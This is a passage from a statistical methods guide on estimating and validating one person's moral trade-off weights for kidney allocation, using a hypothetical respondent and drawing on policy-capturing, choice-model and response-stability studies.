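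A standard error of 0.30 is realistic for one person, since about 60 randomly drawn pairs would produce it if years range from 0 to 25 and dependants from 0 to 2. The two sittings planned above leave only 28 pairs for estimation. If those pairs were random, the error would rise to about 0.43 and the interval would just include zero. Halving the error takes four times as many answers. The first group of participants whose data Cousins and colleagues analysed had given about 383 usable answers each over ten days. That many answers from Ruth would narrow the range to roughly 6 to 10 years, if her priorities stayed the same throughout.

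The weight on years is also an estimate, so holding it fixed makes the interval too narrow. The *delta method* corrects for this. If a is the weight per dependant, b the weight per year, and r = a ÷ b the exchange rate, then

variance of r ≈ [variance of a + r² × variance of b − 2r × covariance of a and b] ÷ b²

With 60 random pairs, the standard error of b would be about 0.035 and the correlation between the two errors about 0.3. The standard error of the exchange rate would then be about 3.4 years, and the interval would run from about 1 to 15 years. Hess adds that the analyst can estimate the exchange rate directly by writing the score as b × (years + r × dependants). This gives the same best fit and standard errors, but makes the program more sensitive to its starting values.

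Hess recommends against a common shortcut, in which the analyst simulates many plausible values of a and b and looks at the spread of their ratios. The result depends on how the analyst wrote the formula, and a few simulated values of b near zero produce gigantic ratios. A *profile interval* avoids both problems. The analyst fixes the exchange rate at, for example, 3 years, refits everything else, and notes how far the log-likelihood drops from its peak. The 95% interval contains every exchange rate for which the drop is less than 1.92. With few answers, the interval is often lopsided, and it can show that the data put no upper limit on the rate.

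Wide intervals also make it risky to decide which factors a person uses by testing whether each weight differs significantly from zero. *A note on determining the number of cues used in judgment analysis* (Beckstead, 2023) discusses this practice as a problem of type II error (missing an effect that exists). With a standard error of 0.30, a true weight of 0.80 fails the usual test about a quarter of the time. A true weight of 0.40, at which a dependant is still worth four years, fails it almost three quarters of the time. Ruth's profile should therefore keep factors with uncertain weights and mark them as uncertain.

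A person may care about a moral dimension even when their estimated weight on it is exactly zero. In *How To Understand Your Morality, Using Data*, Over and Greenberg (2025) had 359 Americans each rate the immorality of about 130 described actions, and fitted a separate regression to each person's ratings. Of the 15 moral dimensions they kept, dishonesty was the most widely used, yet 14% of participants had a weight of zero on it. Over and Greenberg don't conclude that these people have no objection to lying. The dimensions overlap, so unfairness or disloyalty may already have accounted for what those participants disliked about the lies.

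### Which index of importance to report

Readers of a profile usually want to know which factor counts most, but policy-capturing researchers have long disagreed about how to measure this. The main measures are the raw weight, the standardised weight (the raw weight multiplied by the factor's standard deviation across the cases), and the simple correlation between the factor and the judgments. Hoffman's relative weights combine the standardised weight with the correlation.

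*Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) argues for the raw weight because it states how much the judgment should change when a factor changes by one unit, and because it should stay the same however the factors are correlated across the cases. In its experiment, 14 people judged cases under three different patterns of correlation between the factors. Their raw weights did not change significantly between patterns, while the standardised weights and the correlations did. With only 14 judges, the experiment could have missed moderate changes in the raw weights, but the shift in the other indices is expected from how they are calculated. If the parents in Ruth's cases also tended to gain more years, her choices would correlate more strongly with years even though she weighed years exactly as before.

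Health economists mostly report an index of each factor's importance instead. *Using discrete choice experiment to investigate public preferences for osteoporosis community-level management* warns against ranking factors by comparing their coefficients, and *Attributes in stated preference elicitation studies on colorectal cancer screening*, a review, calculates importance from ranges. For each factor, the analyst takes the difference between the highest and lowest contribution it can make and divides it by the sum of those differences over all factors. Here are three indices for Ruth under the two designs, leaving waiting time aside.

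| Index | Years from 0 to 25: years / dependants | Years from 0 to 10: years / dependants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw weight | 0.10 / 0.80 | 0.10 / 0.80 |
| Standardised weight | 0.72 / 0.65 | 0.29 / 0.65 |
| Share of summed ranges | 61% / 39% | 38% / 62% |

Only the raw weights stay the same when the design changes. But they can't rank the factors either, since measuring life in decades instead of years would turn 0.10 into 1.0 and put it above the 0.80 for a dependant. The two camps are answering different questions. An AI system should be given the raw weights and their units, because it needs both to judge new patients. A human reader can use the share of ranges to see which factor did most to separate the patients in one particular set of cases.

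A factor's share of relative importance depends on the range of levels tested, so quoting the share without the range can mislead. *Factors influencing oncologists’ decisions for germline BRCA testing and adjuvant therapy selection* (2026) treats a factor with twice the relative importance of another as twice as important, but this holds only for the levels in that survey. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial on choice experiments, adds that simply giving a factor more levels can raise its apparent importance.

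Some recent studies use Shapley values, a game-theory measure of how much each factor contributes to a model's predictions, averaged over the orders in which the factors could be added. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani and colleagues used them to count how many factors a participant relied on, with the cutoff at a 10% share. In a weighted-sum model with independent factors, a factor's Shapley value for a case is its weight times its distance from its average. A factor that barely varies across the cases therefore gets a small share however strongly the person feels about it, which is also a limitation of the share of ranges.

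### Borrowing strength from other respondents

When each person has given only a few dozen answers, researchers often use everyone else's answers to improve the estimate of that person's weights. In *hierarchical* estimation, they assume that each person's weights come from a distribution across the group, and estimate the distribution and the individual weights together. This pulls a person's estimated weights toward the group average, more strongly if their answers are few or erratic than if they are many and consistent.

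In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018), Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues applied this to the Moral Machine, where a visitor typically judged 13 accidents. They described each outcome by 18 abstract features, such as whether the people were old or were doctors. They drew groups of 4 to 128 respondents from a pool of 10,000, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers, and predicted the remaining five. Eight answers alone can't determine 18 weights, but the model also used the answers of others in the group, and its predictions improved steadily as the group grew. A model that treated every respondent separately did not improve, because other people's answers could not affect it.

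Their model also estimates which weights tend to go together in the group. If people who favour infants usually favour pregnant women too, a person's answer about infants changes the estimate of their weight on pregnancy. This speeds up learning, but a person's profile can then include a view on a question they never answered.

For a single weight, the calculation is approximately

pooled estimate = s × own estimate + (1 − s) × group average

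where s = (spread across people)² ÷ [(spread across people)² + (standard error)²].

Suppose that in Ruth's group the weights for a dependant average 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.30. Her own estimate is 0.80 with a standard error of 0.30, so s is 0.5 and the pooled estimate is 0.55. At 0.10 per year, a dependant is then worth 5.5 years instead of 8. If she answered four times as many questions, her standard error would be about 0.15, s would be 0.8, and the pooled estimate would be 0.70.

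On average this makes estimates more accurate, because many extreme individual estimates are partly luck. But it makes them less accurate for people who really are unusual. A respondent who believes that parenthood should never count, and whose own estimate is exactly zero, gets a pooled weight of 0.15. A system using that figure would give a parent a bonus of one and a half years of life per child on behalf of someone who rejects any such bonus. A respondent with a weight of 2.0, for whom a dependant is worth 20 years, gets a pooled weight of 1.15. These errors may be acceptable in a forecast of what most people will choose. They matter more in a profile meant to represent one person's moral view, because they are largest for the people whose views are furthest from the group average.

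Some studies fit one set of weights to a whole group. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits 24 weights to each of 137 countries' Moral Machine answers and treats each country as one voter. These weights describe a national average and reveal little about any one citizen. When researchers have hundreds of answers per person, a separate model for each person does better than a shared one, as *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) found in two sets of kidney choices collected over two weeks. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, a single language model trained on half of everyone's answers also made more errors than models of individual participants. That comparison is harder to interpret because the shared model was GPT-2, a small, old language model that read the cases as text.

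These results are consistent with Kim's, because his respondents each gave eight answers for fitting and the respondents here gave hundreds. They are evidence against a single shared set of weights, but they don't test hierarchical estimation, which would have barely changed the estimates for people with that many answers. For Ruth, who gave 28 answers, the analyst should report the estimate from her answers alone next to the pooled one. If the two differ enough to change decisions, as 8 and 5.5 years would, the best remedy is to ask her more questions about that trade-off.

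### Testing the weights on held-out cases

A model with enough factors can fit any list of answers, so the analyst tests it on the held-out cases. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of these cases in which the respondent chose the patient with the higher predicted probability.

Cousins and colleagues ran such tests on the kidney choices of 55 of Boerstler's participants. For each person they fitted models to 70% of the answers, predicted the other 30%, and repeated this with 20 different splits. Logistic regression, which uses a plain weighted sum, was right 90% of the time in one study and 89% in the other. Decision trees were right 83% and 79% of the time, and random forests, which combine many trees, 86% and 85%. The best of the team's own more flexible models reached 90% in both studies, so it predicted these participants' choices little or no better than the weighted sum.

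A model's accuracy should be compared with a baseline. Random guessing, which gets 50%, is too easy to beat, because some patients are better candidates on almost every factor and nearly anyone would choose them. Another person's weights are a more demanding baseline. When Boerstler and colleagues compared logistic models of different participants in their first study, the models agreed on 80% of cases on average, and agreement between pairs ranged from 52% to 97%. A model that predicts 80% of Ruth's choices may therefore have learned little about Ruth in particular. The obvious baseline for her is her own stated rule.

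Ruth's inconsistency also limits how accurately any model can predict her choices. If her weights really are 0.10 and 0.80, even a researcher who knew them exactly would correctly predict only about 72% of her choices between randomly drawn patients, and her stated rule would predict about 66%. The participants in the kidney studies were evidently more consistent than Ruth or had easier cases.

Twelve held-out cases are too few to detect a gap of six points. If the model gets 10 of 12 right, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 55% to 95%. In roughly four out of five random pairs, Ruth's weights and her stated rule predict the same choice, so those pairs can't show which predicts better. It would take around 400 random pairs to tell the two apart reliably.

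The analyst can get more out of a small sample in several ways. In *cross-validation*, the program leaves out one of the 28 cases, refits the weights to the other 27, predicts the missing answer, and repeats this until every answer has served as a test. A score based on probabilities is also more informative than a count of right and wrong answers. The *log score* of a prediction is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual answer, so lower is better. A coin toss scores 0.69 on every case. A model that gave the actual answer 55% scores 0.60, and one that gave it only 5% scores 3.0, so the log score penalizes confident errors heavily. The analyst can also include some test pairs on which the fitted weights and the stated rule disagree, such as a parent of two against a childless patient who would gain ten more years. These pairs should come from a separate session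 after the first fit. Because they overrepresent the conflict between the two rules, the analyst should report their results separately from those of the random pairs.

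## When people use thresholds and rules of thumb instead of weights

Even a good score on held-out cases doesn't show that Ruth weighs one factor against another. The weights used so far (0.10 per year gained, 0.80 per child and 0.05 per year waited) reproduce her first four answers, but so do two rules that work quite differently.

| Rule | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
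| Ruth's answers | B | A | B | A |
| Weights | B | A | B | A |
| Threshold for children | B | A | B | A |
| Years first, then children | B | A | B | A |
| Counting the factors on each side | tie | A | A | B |
| Children first, then years | B | A | B | B |

Under the threshold rule, a patient gets 1.2 for having children, however many, and the other weights stay the same. Under the years-first rule, if one patient would gain at least ten more years than the other, Ruth picks that patient. Otherwise she picks the patient with more children or, if they have the same number, the one who would gain more years.

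If Ruth made no mistakes, two more cases would separate these three rules. In the first, a parent of two competes with a parent of one who would gain four more years, and only the threshold rule favours the parent of one. In the second, a parent of two competes with a childless patient who would gain eleven more years, and only the years-first rule favours the childless patient.

### The main shortcuts

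Psychologists call such rules *heuristics*, meaning strategies that ignore part of the information to make a decision faster or easier. A person who uses a *threshold* considers only whether a value passes some point, not by how much. *Tallying* means counting the factors that favour each side and ignoring the size of each difference. In *take-the-best*, the person goes through the factors in order of importance and decides by the first one that separates the options. A factor can also be *conditional*, as when someone compares years gained only between patients without children.

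If every factor is yes-or-no, tallying and take-the-best are special sets of weights, with tallying giving every factor the same weight. Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025), in *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, studied people who chose between two products using yes-or-no ratings from four experts. They wrote take-the-best as weights of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, from the most reliable expert to the least. Each weight is larger than all the later ones together, so the less reliable experts can never outvote a more reliable one.

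A single weighting formula can reproduce tallying, take-the-best and strategies in between. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system of language models that proposes theories of choice and tests them on people online. In one of its theories, a person's weight for each expert is the expert's reliability raised to a personal exponent. Suppose the reliabilities are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. An exponent of 0 turns them all into 1, which gives the same choices as tallying, and an exponent of 1 leaves them unchanged. An exponent of 10 turns them into about 0.35, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.01, which gives the same choices as take-the-best. So choices alone can't show whether a person weighs yes-or-no factors or follows a rule. They sometimes can when the factors are graded, such as years of life,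 because some rules ignore the size of a difference and no set of weights does.

### How a straight line misreads a threshold

Suppose a respondent adds 1.2 to a patient's score if the patient has any dependants, no matter how many. Patients with 0, 1 and 2 dependants then get 0, 1.2 and 1.2. The best straight line through these three points rises by 0.6 per dependant, and logistic regression gives almost the same figure.

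| Comparison | True advantage | Advantage on the straight line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One dependant against none | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Two dependants against one | 0 | 0.6 |
| Two dependants against none | 1.2 | 1.2 |

At 0.10 per year of life, this respondent treats the first dependant as worth twelve years and the second as worth nothing, while the linear model assigns six years to each. If a childless patient would gain nine more years than a parent of one, the respondent favours the parent, but the model predicts the opposite choice. The error gets worse outside the tested range, where the model would assign 24 years to four dependants instead of the true twelve.

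Using the wrong model barely lowers accuracy. If years gained range from 0 to 25 and dependants from 0 to 2, the threshold and the straight line imply different choices in only about 8% of random pairs of patients, and most of these are close calls. For a respondent as erratic as Ruth, the wrong model would therefore be only about one percentage point less accurate.

### What people describe when they explain their choices

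Interviews about kidney allocation by Keswani and colleagues show how people explain such choices in their own words. The team recruited 20 American adults online and asked each to imagine joining a hospital committee writing new allocation rules. After discussing which factors should count, participants reasoned aloud about three pairs of patients. In the first pair, two factors the participant had called relevant favored different patients. The second and third pairs were the same for everyone, and the team chose them because people in an earlier study had often changed their answers on them. Participants split 14 to 6 on one of these pairs and 12 to 8 on the other.

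Half the participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. One considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, because the suffering would be enormous whether one child or two lost a parent. The same person ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it was too small to matter. Several counted waiting time only when it fell between five and ten years. The interviewers had told them that patients survive on dialysis for five to ten years on average, so this threshold probably came from the briefing, and better survival figures might change it.

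Others ranked the factors. One participant compared years of life first, and considered dependants only if the years were close. Another gave three points to one patient and two points to the other, then noted that the factors favoring the patient with three points were also the more important ones. Some factors were conditional. Two participants thought child dependants mattered only if the children were young, or if the patient was young and so probably had young children. Another gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other ways.

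People can also use a rule of thumb to settle a dilemma. One participant chose by years of life only after failing to decide otherwise. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that a person may hold several priorities that they can't trade off, and that a forced choice then hides the conflict. In their simulations, letting respondents report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed. If a respondent can answer "I can't decide" and then say what they would do if pressed, the elicitor can record the second answer as a tie-break rather than a settled priority.

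Flanigan and Si also point to concerns that a single comparison of two patients can't capture. Someone may want childless patients as a group to receive a fair share of kidneys. That person's choice between two patients then depends on who gets the other kidneys, which the comparison doesn't show.

Despite these rules, most participants said that giving each factor a priority weight described their approach best. They could say which weights were larger, but not by how much. The interviews are limited evidence of how people decide, because three pairs are very few and thinking aloud may encourage people to produce rules. The researchers also noticed that many participants confused their own strategy with the policy they would recommend. Four participants changed their minds about whether a factor was relevant, including one who had dismissed working hours and then used them as a sign of quality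 of life.

Thirteen participants thought AI could be useful in kidney allocation, and seventeen wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. One worried that AI systems "don't think like a human" and might have different priorities. Another welcomed the difference, because a computer could do the "cold math" and spare people the guilt.

### A model that edits each factor first

Cousins and colleagues designed a model that can represent many of these rules. In its first stage, the model *edits* each factor, replacing the raw value with a score. In its second stage, it adds up the scores and compares the patients. With the logistic formula for the second stage, the model is

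ln [P(A) ÷ P(B)] = [h₁(A₁) − h₁(B₁)] + … + [hₖ(Aₖ) − hₖ(Bₖ)]

Here h₁ is the editing rule for the first factor. For the threshold respondent, the rule for dependants is h(0) = 0 and h(1) = h(2) = 1.2. If the person ignores a factor, its h is flat. If every h is a straight line, the model is the ordinary choice model.

The team derived this form from five assumptions, or axioms, about how a person chooses:

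- The order of presentation makes no difference, so the chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over A add up to 1.
- The chance of choosing A over B and the chance of choosing B over C together determine the chance of choosing A over C.
- For any patient and any probability between 0 and 1, there is some possible rival against whom the person would choose that patient with exactly that probability. This is a technical condition.
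- The effect of changing two factors at once follows from the effects of changing each one alone.
- A looser version of the fourth axiom applies only to factors outside a chosen set of condition factors. The score for years gained can then depend on whether the patient has dependants.

The first three axioms imply that each patient has a single overall score and that only the difference between two scores matters. Adding the fourth axiom splits that score into one term per factor. If the fifth axiom replaces the fourth, the terms can depend on the condition factors.

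Cousins and colleagues describe their axioms as weaker than the classical ones, but they still exclude some rules from the interviews. Suppose a respondent ignores gaps of less than five years of life and decides by waiting time instead. Patient X would gain 20 years and has waited one year, Y would gain 17 and has waited three, and Z would gain 14 and has waited five. The respondent picks Y over X and Z over Y, but X over Z, because X would gain six more years than Z. Giving each patient a single score cannot produce this cycle. Tallying causes a similar problem because it treats two dependants against none the same as one against none.

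The team tested the model on the 55 kidney participants mentioned earlier (15 from Boerstler's first study and 40 from the second) and on five simulated deciders. Each simulated decider followed rules taken from the interviews and gave 1,000 answers. The table shows average accuracy on held-out answers.

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated deciders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-stage, fitted to probabilities | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
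| Two-stage, fitted to choices only | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Sum of smooth curves, one per factor | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Small neural network | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The two-stage model barely improves on logistic regression for real people. Its four-point gain on simulated deciders is less impressive because most of them followed thresholds and similar rules that the model can express. For the one exception, a decider who simply tallied, the model did not beat both logistic regression and the neural network.

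The two-stage model's fitted editing rules are more informative than its accuracy. The researchers simulated a decider, DM1, who gave one point to the patient who would gain more years of life, one to any patient with dependants, and one to any patient who had waited more than six years. They then added random noise to the difference in points, enough to reverse a one-point lead about 16% of the time. The two-stage model predicted 76% of DM1's choices, compared with 74% for logistic regression and 68% for a decision tree. It also found the jumps at the first dependant and after six years of waiting, while logistic regression showed only steady slopes. Because the researchers wrote DM1's rule, they could check the fitted rules against it.

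The team had no such check for P4, a real participant in the first study. According to the two-stage model, P4 cared most about dependants and drinking and mostly ignored past crimes. The first dependant counted for much more than the second, and years gained mattered only for patients without dependants. Logistic regression showed only that dependants and drinking came first and that crimes hardly counted. The two-stage model was 78% accurate and logistic regression was 76% accurate, a gap too small to establish the more detailed account by itself. P4 could have confirmed or rejected that account, and the team says such models still need testing with users.

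The extra detail requires more answers. With four factors at three levels each, logistic regression estimates four weights. The two-stage model with one condition factor has twenty free numbers: two for the condition factor, and two for each of the other three factors at each level of the condition factor. In the team's tests with 10 to 100 training answers, the two-stage model needed fewer answers than the other models to reach high accuracy. But a model can predict well before there are enough answers to estimate all twenty numbers reliably, so 28 answers from Ruth would be a poor basis for describing her editing rules.

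### When prediction is enough

Cousins and colleagues suggest that accurate prediction may be all that a recommender system needs. The same holds for other uses where mistakes do little harm and new cases resemble the tested ones. A moral profile often has to cover cases unlike those tested. If no patient in the data had more than two dependants, the model's form determines the answer for a patient with four. The person also has to be able to review the profile. Someone who thinks a second child adds nothing can't sensibly approve a weight of 0.6 per child, even if it predicts most of their choices.

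Many people say they care about process too. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 Americans to compare three equally accurate kinds of AI. One could not explain its decisions, one explained them accurately but reasoned in a way foreign to humans, and one explained them and reasoned as a thoughtful, informed person would. A majority preferred the human-like system in 5 of 16 domains, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail and military targeting. Participants were least likely to prefer any one system for predicting weather and scheduling meetings.

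The wording probably favored the human-like system, since "foreign" is not a neutral word. The survey also compared the systems with a thoughtful person in general, so it is better evidence that people want reasoning they can follow than that they want a system to copy their own shortcuts.

Critics reply that trust in AI should depend on performance, whatever the process. That is reasonable for weather forecasts, which people can compare with the weather. But a kidney model's accuracy only measures agreement with the person's earlier choices, so it can't show whether the model handles an unfamiliar case for reasons the person would accept.

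Some differences in how people make decisions matter more than others. Keswani and colleagues describe military medics who would delegate decisions to colleagues with a different tolerance for personal risk, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to someone who favoured their own group. An elicitor should therefore be especially careful to record which factors a person rules out, since that person may tolerate a small error in a weight but not the use of a factor they have ruled out.

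### Finding what the model leaves out

Researchers can look for rules that a simple model misses by comparing it with a flexible one. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) did this with about 15 million Moral Machine decisions. The simple model had a value for each type of character and penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. It predicted 75.6% of held-out choices, while a neural network that could combine the same facts in any way predicted 76.8%.

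They then examined the dilemmas on which the two models disagreed most. Many set a person crossing illegally against an animal crossing legally. In one, the simple model predicted that 70% of people would let the human die, while the network predicted 27% and the true figure was 30%. In the simple model, the combined penalties outweighed the human's extra value, but most people saved the human anyway. The researchers added a rule that humans come before animals, and later found that it needed an exception for criminals. After four rounds of such changes, the simple model matched the network's 76.8%. In a separate experiment, participants choosing between a human and a dog saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other people.

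Comparing the simple model directly with the data would have been misleading. In the dilemma where the two differed most, 99% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The network had learned from the similar cases and predicted that 17% would do so in this one.

Binz and colleagues later automated the search using Centaur, a model trained on many psychology experiments. Centaur flagged choices that a simple model should have predicted, and a language model then rewrote the simple model. Within five rounds, the rewritten models fit the product task almost as well as Centaur did. Several gave extra weight to the most reliable expert, which put them between take-the-best and an ordinary weighted sum.

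A neural network is little use with one person's few dozen answers. Agrawal and colleagues found that theirs did worse than the simple models on small datasets. For Ruth, the analyst can add one suspected rule at a time:

score = a × years + b × children + c × (1 if any children, otherwise 0)

If she uses the threshold, b should be near 0 and c near 1.2. But the two terms for children have a correlation of 0.87 when 0, 1 and 2 children are equally common. With 60 random pairs, the standard error of b would rise from 0.30 to about 0.60, and that of c would be about 1.0, so an analyst could easily miss a true c of 1.2.

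Jagadish and colleagues' system addresses this problem by designing experiments for which rival theories predict different choices. For Ruth, one such experiment is a choice between a parent of two and a parent of one who would gain four more years. She would pick the parent of two 60% of the time if she weighs each child, and 40% of the time if she uses the threshold. Because her choices are so erratic, it would take about 40 choices like this to tell the two theories apart reliably.

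It is easier to ask Ruth whether a second child matters to her, and then check her answer against her behaviour. In a position paper, Keswani and colleagues suggest using an *information board*, which hides each patient's details until the person chooses to reveal them. If Ruth says that the number of children is irrelevant once a patient has any, the board could list "any children?" and "how many?" as separate items. If she kept opening the second, that would be evidence against her account.

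## Checking a person's judgments for consistency

Ruth's answers can support a set of weights, or a threshold, only if she would answer much the same way on another day. An elicitor can test this with five kinds of check.

| Check | Example | What a failure may point to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated case | Case 3 again, a week later | Noise or a change of mind |
| Swapped positions | Case 3 with the patients on opposite sides of the screen | A habit of choosing one side |
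| Dominated option | A patient who would gain fewer years, has fewer children and has waited less than the other | Inattention or a misunderstood factor |
| Transitivity | X against Y, Y against Z, and X against Z | A rule that compares patients without scoring each one |
| Equivalent wording | "Who should get the kidney?" and "Who should go without it?" | Sensitivity to wording |

An option is *dominated* if it is worse than its rival on at least one factor and better on none. *Transitivity* means that someone who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. In *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data*, Johnson, Yang and Reed found that people taking health surveys failed the repeated-case check more often than any other. They found no transitivity failures, but only three of their data summaries included that test.

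### What a failed check shows

A single failure is weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose Ruth must choose between a parent of one who would gain 20 years and a childless patient who would gain 15. Under her weights, the parent leads by 5 × 0.10 + 0.80 = 1.30. The choice model still gives her a 21% chance of picking the childless patient, even though that option is dominated.

Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health*, made this calculation for 14 published tests. In only two tests did more participants pick the dominated option than the model predicted, and in seven, fewer did. The highest failure rate was 21%, in a test where neither option was actually dominated. Even so, almost half the studies that included a dominance test used it to exclude participants. Tervonen and colleagues warn that excluding people this way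 can bias a sample, for instance against those who are less comfortable with numbers.

The seven tests with fewer failures than predicted suggest that the logistic formula overstates the error rate on obvious cases. A dominance test still works best with a wide gap between the patients. For example, if one patient would gain 25 years and has two children, and the other would gain one year and has none, the first patient's lead is 4.0 and the predicted failure rate is 2%.

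Jonker, Roudijk and Maas, in *The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks*, compared repeated and dominated cases with a third way to screen respondents, the *root likelihood*. This is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the person's actual answers. Ruth's first four answers had a joint probability of 19%, so her root likelihood is the fourth root of 0.19, or 0.66. A coin toss would score 0.50. The root likelihood requires no extra questions, and in all but one of their scenarios it identified bad response patterns considerably better than repeated and dominated cases did. But a low score can also mean that the person follows a rule the model leaves out.

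Some researchers also flag people who decide by one factor alone, which would include anyone who really followed Ruth's stated rule. MacDonald, Gonzalez Sepulveda and colleagues recommend treating such "failures" as unexpected answers to investigate further, in *Strong Preferences or Simplifying Heuristics*.

Noise can produce cycles too. Suppose X leads Y by 0.5 and Y leads Z by 0.5. If Ruth judges all three pairs once, the choice model gives a 21% chance that her answers form a cycle. The two possible cycles (X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, or the reverse) are equally likely under the model. So if the elicitor repeats the three pairs and keeps getting the same cycle, noise is a poor explanation. The respondent described earlier, who ignores gaps of less than five years and then decides by waiting time, would produce the same cycle every time.

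The analyst can check for a habit of choosing one side by adding a constant to the formula for the log-odds of choosing the patient on the left. If the constant is 0.6, Ruth picks the left-hand patient in 65% of ties. With 60 random pairs, the constant's standard error is about 0.30, so the check would miss a weaker habit. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found no such habit among people choosing between two AI responses. When the elicitor has randomised the sides, a side habit mostly adds noise and does not favour any factor.

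### Response stability

*Response stability* is the share of repeated presentations of one case on which a person gives their own most frequent answer:

response stability = times the person gave their most frequent answer ÷ times they saw the case

If Ruth sees case 3 ten times and picks B eight times, her response stability is 80%. The minimum is 50%, but someone who tosses a coin will usually score higher, because one answer will come up more often by luck. On average, a coin-tosser scores 75% with two presentations, 66% with six and 59% with twenty, so scores from different numbers of presentations are not directly comparable.

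Boerstler's team measured how consistently people answered repeated questions in the two kidney studies described earlier. Participants judged 60 pairs a day in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six of the pairs appeared in every session. The analysis covered people who gave at least 300 answers, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. On pairs designed to be easy, stability was about 99%. On the three controversial pairs in the second study, it averaged 86% to 88%, and individuals ranged from 50% to 100%. Only five of the 52 never changed an answer to a repeated pair.

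Misclicks can't explain much of this instability, because the second study asked participants to confirm each choice in a pop-up window and they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues also found no sign that haste was the cause. On one controversial pair, participants took 13.7 seconds on average when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. The number of factors on which the patients differed did not explain the instability well either. Answers were least stable when the weights estimated for a participant gave the two patients similar scores.

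*Moral Change or Noise?*, the larger follow-up from November 2025, used the same method with eight factors. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session again had 60 comparisons, including the six repeated pairs described earlier. Keswani and colleagues found that participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. One sentence in the paper describes response stability as the share of answers that deviate, but the paper's formula is the one given above. As in the earlier study, participants were less stable when their own weights made the decision close. They were also less stable if they relied on more factors, and slightly less stable if they took longer.

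Both studies lost many participants before the end. The people who stayed were probably more conscientious than average, so a typical online respondent may give less stable answers than they did. But the participants had nothing at stake, and a doctor or patient might answer more carefully.

Judgments outside kidney allocation vary by similar amounts. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked people three times, 6 to 8 days apart, about dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others. According to Boerstler and colleagues' summary, 8% to 20% of participants switched between saying that the person should and should not do it. People comparing AI responses may be even less stable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. Where their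 first preference had been slight, they preferred the same response in only 17 of 29 comparisons.

### The ceiling on prediction

Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a case 86% of the time and the rest of their answers are unpredictable. The best a model can do is predict the usual answer every time, which makes it right 86% of the time. Two presentations of the case will agree even less often, because each can go either way:

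0.86 × 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.14 = 0.76

If p is the chance of the usual answer and a is the chance that two presentations agree, then a = p² + (1 − p)², and

p = [1 + √(2a − 1)] ÷ 2

An analyst who sees 76% agreement between two presentations should therefore put the ceiling on a model's accuracy for that case at 86%. Analysts often mistake the 76% for the ceiling, which makes a model that scores 80% look impossibly good.

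The second formula overestimates the ceiling when the analyst averages agreement over easy and hard cases before applying it. Under Ruth's weights, her answers to two presentations of a randomly drawn pair would agree about 63% of the time. The formula then gives a ceiling of about 76%, but the correct figure is 72%. The analyst can avoid this error by repeating each case often enough to estimate its ceiling separately, then averaging the ceilings.

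Ruth's two sittings don't provide enough data for this. Only six cases appeared in both. If she gave the same answer in four of them, her true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 22% to 96%. A few repeated cases can reveal gross carelessness, but they can't establish a ceiling for one person. That would take several more sittings, with the repeated cases spread across them.

In Boerstler's second study, where people saw each repeated pair up to 20 times, stability averaged 93% across the easy and controversial pairs. Cousins and colleagues predicted 89% to 90% of held-out answers from the same study. If the repeated pairs were typical of the rest, even a perfect description of each participant would have raised that accuracy by only three or four percentage points.

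The ceiling applies to predicting a person's next answer. An AI system might instead need to know the person's usual answer, and presenting the same case several times helps identify it. If the person gives their usual answer 86% of the time, the majority answer from three independent presentations will match it 95% of the time. Majority answers are therefore a fairer test of a model meant to capture someone's settled view.

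### Model stability

Repeated cases reveal whether particular answers change. *Model stability* measures whether the pattern behind all the answers changes. It is the agreement, beyond what chance would produce, between models fitted to different sessions:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The analyst fits a separate model to each session, uses both models to predict the person's judgments on the same large set of random pairs, and counts how often the predictions match. If they match on 80% of pairs and would match on 50% by chance, model stability is (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ 0.50 = 0.60. A value of 1 means the predictions always match, and 0 means they match no more often than they would by chance.

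Two such models will differ even if the person never changes, since each rests on a limited number of answers. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by simulating respondents who followed a fixed list of rules without error. Random forests trained on different sessions of the same simulated respondent agreed on about 88% of pairs. For real participants the figure was about 80%, only slightly higher than the 73% to 75% for models of two different people.

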